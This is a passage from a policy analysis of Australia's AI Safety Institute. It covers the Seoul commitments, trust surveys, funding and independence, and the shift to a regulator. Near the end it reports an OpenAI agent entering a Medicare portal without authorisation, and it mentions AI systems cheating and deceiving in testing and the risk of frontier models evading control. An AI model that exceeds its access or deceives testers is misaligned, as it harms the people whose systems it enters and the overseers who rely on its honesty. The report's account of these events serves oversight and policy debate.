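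The government did not formally respond to the committee until 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the report. It said that established laws on privacy, consumer protection, online safety, discrimination and other subjects would "remain the foundation" of its approach. It said the institute would support this system by helping ministers and regulators keep the laws up to date, but would not itself be a regulator. It also listed narrower measures, such as a planned duty of care for online platforms and restrictions on apps that create fake nude images.

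Labor had moved away from its own senators' recommendation and towards the Coalition's dissent, which had called for relying on existing laws first and passing an AI Act only if they proved inadequate. The government could still legislate if the institute found gaps. But the campaign had wanted binding duties in place before a serious failure, and under the new approach someone would first have to show that existing laws were not enough.

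Hunter Jay, a software engineer quoted in the campaign's town hall publicity, wrote to the government to object. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, Jay (2026) welcomed the institute but argued that ministers were ignoring the two most important risks, the misuse of highly capable models and the loss of human control over them. His criticism on misuse is too strong, because the government had mentioned AI-enabled crime and a group of agencies working on synthetic biology and AI. His criticism on loss of control is more persuasive, because the government had not explained what it would do if testing showed that a frontier model could evade control.

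### How far the letters caused the decision

Sadler said in the campaign's November release that the institute "wouldn't have happened without" the hundreds of people who had signed letters, made submissions and contacted MPs.

There is some evidence for this. Sadler's testimony led fairly directly to Pocock's recommendation, and the government later cited the institute in its reply to that recommendation. InnovationAus mentioned that a group of AI safety experts had called for action earlier in the year. The ministers relied on the Seoul commitment, which the campaign had raised repeatedly and which Husic had left without a public plan.

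None of this shows that ministers acted because of the letters. The government's reply to Pocock came four months after the announcement, and InnovationAus reported the experts' demand without saying that it had persuaded anyone. Officials already knew what Australia had signed in Seoul. The UTS Human Technology Institute also linked the announcement to Australia's 2024 decision to join the international network of safety institutes. Neither minister mentioned the letters in the written statement or at the press conference, but this proves little because politicians seldom credit the people who lobby them.

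The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, had also called for an institute, and its support would have reassured a government worried about investment. The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) had recommended one in an investment blueprint, but the blueprint probably came too late to affect the decision. ATSE's *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025) notes that the academy had published it only the week before, and Ayres said his department had been working on the institute for months. The unions had campaigned for a broader government response to AI, which added to the pressure for action but did not necessarily determine the form that action took.

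The signatories called for both an institute and an AI Act in the same letter, but ministers accepted only the institute. The institute was backed by an international commitment and by big business, while several industry groups had told the Senate committee that they preferred existing laws to a new Act. Those differences explain the outcome better than the number or expertise of the signatories.

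The letters most likely helped keep attention on the Seoul commitment and made further delay more embarrassing for the government, and they may have brought the announcement forward. The government would probably have created an institute eventually without them. Good Ancestors' private meetings with advisers and MPs could have had more effect than the letters, but there is little public record of them. The department's briefings to Ayres between May and November 2025 would be the best evidence of what persuaded him.

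## Three disputed claims: the Seoul promise, public trust and the institute's adequacy

The documents Australia endorsed in Seoul in May 2024 contain no promise to create an AI safety institute. The letters argued that Australia had made that commitment, and this was their only argument that ministers repeated almost word for word when they announced the institute.

### What Australia signed at Seoul

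In the fourth clause of the Seoul Declaration, the leaders "support existing and ongoing efforts" by the participants to "create or expand AI safety institutes". The same clause also covers research programmes and "other relevant institutions", among them bodies that supervise AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces the full text in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

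In the Seoul clause, the leaders "support" work already under way. None of them undertook to start anything, and the clause has no deadline. A country could also contribute through a research programme. The campaign quoted the words about creating or expanding institutes but left out "support" before them and the alternatives after them.

The other Seoul documents are no firmer. In the annexed statement of intent, the leaders "commend" work to build institutes and express a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to cooperate through their safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". In *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, the UK government, which co-hosted the summit, described the outcome as a commitment to launch the network together. Australia kept that commitment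 as a founding member of the network and has contributed to several of its joint testing exercises, according to the Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us*.

The campaign also claimed that every other signatory had kept the Seoul promise. The other ten were Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them had institutes by the end of 2024, and France followed in early 2025. Germany and Italy appear to have had no national institute when the campaign made its claim, and to have relied on the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under EU law.

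The claim is therefore true only if the AI Office counts for Germany and Italy. That is a reasonable reading of "other relevant institutions", but on the same reading CSIRO's research could count for Australia. The campaign could have more easily defended the narrower claim that Australia was the only signatory outside the EU without an institute.

The best evidence for the campaign's version comes from the government. At the November press conference, Ayres said Australia had signed up "to deliver our own AI Safety Institute". Ministers may have been relying on an unpublished undertaking that Husic or his officials gave in Seoul. They also had a motive for describing the decision this way, since presenting it as honouring a commitment spared them from explaining why the government had waited 18 months. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had not mentioned an Australian institute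 in its account of the summit. The institute's website now describes the Declaration as confirming "a commitment among countries to advance the science of AI safety", which is closer to the Declaration's wording.

Sadler had a fair political complaint, because Australia had endorsed other countries' institutes and joined a network of them, then gone a year and a half without its own. But Australia had not broken a written promise.

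### Surveys on trust in AI

The argument about trust holds only if an institute makes people trust AI more and people who trust AI more use it more. Most of the survey evidence is about how much people trust AI now, and does not test either condition.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey, carried out for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Stockhead's *Australians less trusting of AI than most countries*. Only 36 per cent of the Australians were willing to trust a range of AI applications, and 30 per cent thought the benefits outweighed the risks, the lowest share of any country. Eighty-three per cent said they would be more willing to trust AI if assurances were in place, such as adherence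 to international standards, responsible governance practices and monitoring of accuracy. These results support the idea that people want someone to check AI systems, but they do not show what effect a government institute in particular would have on trust.

The campaign overstated parts of the study when it released its election scorecard. Australians for AI Safety said half of Australians had experienced or seen harm from AI, whereas the university's summary gives an average of 37 per cent across a range of negative outcomes, including loss of human interaction. The campaign also said trust was at a record low. The researchers compared their results with a survey from late 2022, but *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* cautions that the samples were independent and the comparison shows only general trends.

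*80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024) reports a University of Queensland survey that asked more directly about policy. The survey, conducted in January and February 2024, used a nationally representative sample of 1,141 Australians. Eighty per cent agreed that preventing catastrophic risks from advanced AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Eighty-six per cent wanted a new government body for AI regulation and governance, similar to the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which decides which medicines may be sold in Australia. Such a body would be a regulator, so this result is better evidence of support for an AI Act than for an advisory institute.

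The figure most relevant to the institute comes from the Queensland group's 2025 survey of 933 Australians. On the day the government announced the institute, Australians for AI Safety reported that 90 per cent of respondents would trust AI more if Australia had an institute working to understand AI risks. Two months later, in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) gave a similar figure for a different set of measures: mandatory safety testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. He wrote that nine in ten Australians said "these safeguards" would increase their trust.

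Both statements could be accurate if the survey asked about each measure separately and respondents liked nearly all of them. In that case the 90 per cent figure would be evidence that people approve of safeguards in general, but little evidence of what an institute adds. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the technical report to 26 November 2025. The campaign published the figure the day before, so journalists probably had no chance to check the question's wording.

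### From trust to use

Even a perfectly worded question would record only what people expect to feel. It is easy to agree that an institute would help, and most people would not have heard of one before the question mentioned it. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), published by a philanthropic foundation that campaigns for safer AI, found that only 9 per cent of Australians had heard of the AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan. Once given some basic information, most thought the two could be effective. An institute can't reassure people who don't know it exists, but it might still reassure the hospitals and businesses that decide which systems to buy.

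The Queensland survey also shows how far stated preferences can differ from behaviour. Eighty per cent of respondents said they would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Yet half of Australians in the Melbourne study already used AI regularly.

That figure is also evidence against the idea that people must trust AI before they will use it, because regular users outnumbered those willing to trust it. At his press conference, Ayres called it a contradiction that Australians were apprehensive about AI but "big adopters" of it. Many employees who used AI at work told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on its output without checking it for accuracy.

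When Noetel's group asked what stopped people using AI, 57 per cent named privacy and 32 per cent said they did not trust the companies making it. An institute that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities would do little about privacy, but it might reduce distrust of companies, particularly where a mistake would be serious, such as in medicine. Better safeguards would plausibly raise adoption somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much. Researchers could measure the institute's effect by telling a random half of participants about its work, offering everyone an AI service and comparing how many in each group accepted it.

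Three of the researchers, Noetel, Saeri and Graham, also took part in the campaign's publicity or its town hall. According to the Gradient Institute (2024), Saeri, Sadler and Weatherall served on the organising committee of a 2024 AI safety forum. People who favoured an institute chose the questions, although this does not make the sampling unreliable. The Melbourne team had no comparable role in the campaign, and its study, which KPMG partly funded, contains the least about an institute.

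The government has accepted the argument anyway. In a July 2026 speech, *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton said the greatest threat to Australia's success with AI was "a shortage of trust".

### Funding and independence

The campaign asked for a "well-funded, independent body". The government gave the institute $29.9 million over four years, including $3.5 million in the first financial year (Dudley-Nicholson, *AI on a budget*, AAP). *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) puts the total at $29.4 million, a difference too small to affect the comparison. The table converts the announced budgets to an annual average in Australian dollars, and its last column uses approximate populations.

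| Country | Announced budget | Average per year | Per resident per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | $29.9 million over four years | $7.5 million | 27 cents |
| Canada | $50 million over five years | $10 million | 24 cents |
| Singapore | $11 million a year | $11 million | $1.80 |
| United Kingdom | $120 million a year | $120 million | $1.70 |

Australia spends about as much per person as Canada, so its budget looks less unusual beside Canada's than beside Britain's. However, testing a model costs the same in a small country as in a large one, so total spending matters more than spending per person, and Britain's total is 16 times Australia's.

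The Australian institute's average annual budget also falls just short of the $8 million to $50 million a year proposed by Good Ancestors, the charity that organised the campaign. The slow first year pulls the average down, and the other three years get about $8.8 million each. A budget this close to the requested minimum is hard to describe as "well-funded".

Pocock pressed Ayres on the budget at a Senate hearing in the first half of 2026. He said the government was "really out of step with most Australians" on AI, and asked why it had not announced Kate Conroy's appointment as head of the institute. Ayres called the funding a "substantial investment" and said the institute's capability would grow over time.

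Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* argues for a much larger sum, up to $100 million a year. The article argues that Britain's funding earned its institute early access to new models, an opportunity Australia did not have. These included Anthropic's Mythos, which has serious implications for cyber security. Money is probably part of the explanation, because a developer gains little from giving access to a team that cannot run demanding tests. But the British institute also started two years earlier, and a bigger budget would not immediately provide that experience. The article puts AI's contribution to the economy at up to $115 billion a year by 2030, well below the $600 billion in the campaign's publicity, but $100 million is still less than 0.1% of the lower figure.

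The institute is not formally independent. It belongs to the industry department, which also runs the National AI Centre, the adoption body that Sadler had wanted to keep separate from safety work. Ayres replied that the British and Canadian institutes also sit inside their departments, and that he had "no apprehensions" about getting frank advice from his own. This is a strong answer to the campaign in particular, since Sadler had wanted to copy the British institute. It does less to settle the underlying problem that a minister responsible for the growth of the AI industry will receive the institute's findings and may find some of them inconvenient.

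### Frontier risks and present harms

Conroy is a philosopher who had led work on AI for the Royal Australian Air Force. Noetel had wanted a leader focused on frontier AI, but Weatherall reports that Conroy proposed at the July forum to work on both frontier risks and immediate harms, with attention to those that affect the most marginalised people.

The institute's staffing suggests that frontier work will be a substantial part of what it does. Charlton said the team included people who had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind. Paul Salmon, the human factors researcher who had supported the 2025 letter, was about to join as its safety science research lead.

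Ayres had expected the institute to be running early in 2026, but on 25 May the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) described it as "currently being established". The memorandum provides for Britain and Australia to share testing methods and do joint research, and Canada signed a similar one the same month. Such agreements are a cheap way for a small institute to gain expertise.

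By July the institute was testing frontier models with technical partners, according to Charlton. It was also working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, on the risks that arise when many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision) interact. Even if each agent follows its instructions, the group may fail in a way that no single company can see. A second project, led by CSIRO, examines how people can check whether highly capable systems are doing what their operators intended.

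Advocates of a frontier focus argue that scarce specialists should work on the largest harms. *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*, in the Journal of Cyber Policy, describes an expert assessment in which participants made access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyber attacks or bioweapons, their top policy priority. Forty-two per cent judged the consequences could be "catastrophic", defined as more than 1,000 Australian deaths or $20 billion in damage a year. These are judgements about events that have not happened, so they cannot settle how to divide a budget.

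Weatherall gives more weight to harms that Australians already suffer, including scams, fake nude images and chatbots that isolate teenagers. She wants more money for the institute, but also a digital duty of care for online services and better access to technology for people who lack it.

Charlton sensibly argued that consumer, medical and workplace regulators already understand everyday harms, while frontier risks need a specialist body. With about $7.5 million a year, the institute should spend most of its testing money on work those regulators cannot do, and share with them what it learns about everyday harms.

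### Advice without binding rules

Lawyers worried about the limits of an advisory institute well before it opened. In *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) argued that existing laws fit AI badly because AI systems are complex and partly autonomous, which makes it hard to work out who is legally responsible when they cause harm. Courts had heard almost no test cases involving AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law. The two scholars also doubted that existing agencies would get the money and coordination they needed to fill the gaps.

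Charlton defended the government's approach as "faster rules, applied by regulators who already understand their sectors". He said the institute would identify a risk, help assign it to an agency and provide technical support. This approach works when an agency has authority over the risk and somebody reports the problem.

In June 2026 neither condition was clearly met. An agent built by OpenAI entered a Medicare statistics portal without authorisation on 18 June, and the company did not tell the government until September. In a speech between those dates, Charlton told the forum that examples of AI systems cheating and deceiving were being "discovered in testing, before they can be discovered in the wild". He could not have known that an agent had already entered a government system, because no law required OpenAI to report it promptly, and a larger testing budget would not have changed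 that.

The direct damage was minor, but the government changed course. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a dedicated AI safety regulator and accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026). The planned standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks and quickly notify the government of incidents, including when a model acts against its developer's intentions.

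The review supported the lawyers' concern about responsibility. It was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, and the review suggested a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the institute would carry out independent safety assessments under the new system, and that the regulator could penalise companies that refused them. This would give the institute's tests the legal backing they had lacked. The institute, a small advisory body, would also have a much larger job, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people qualified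 to do it.
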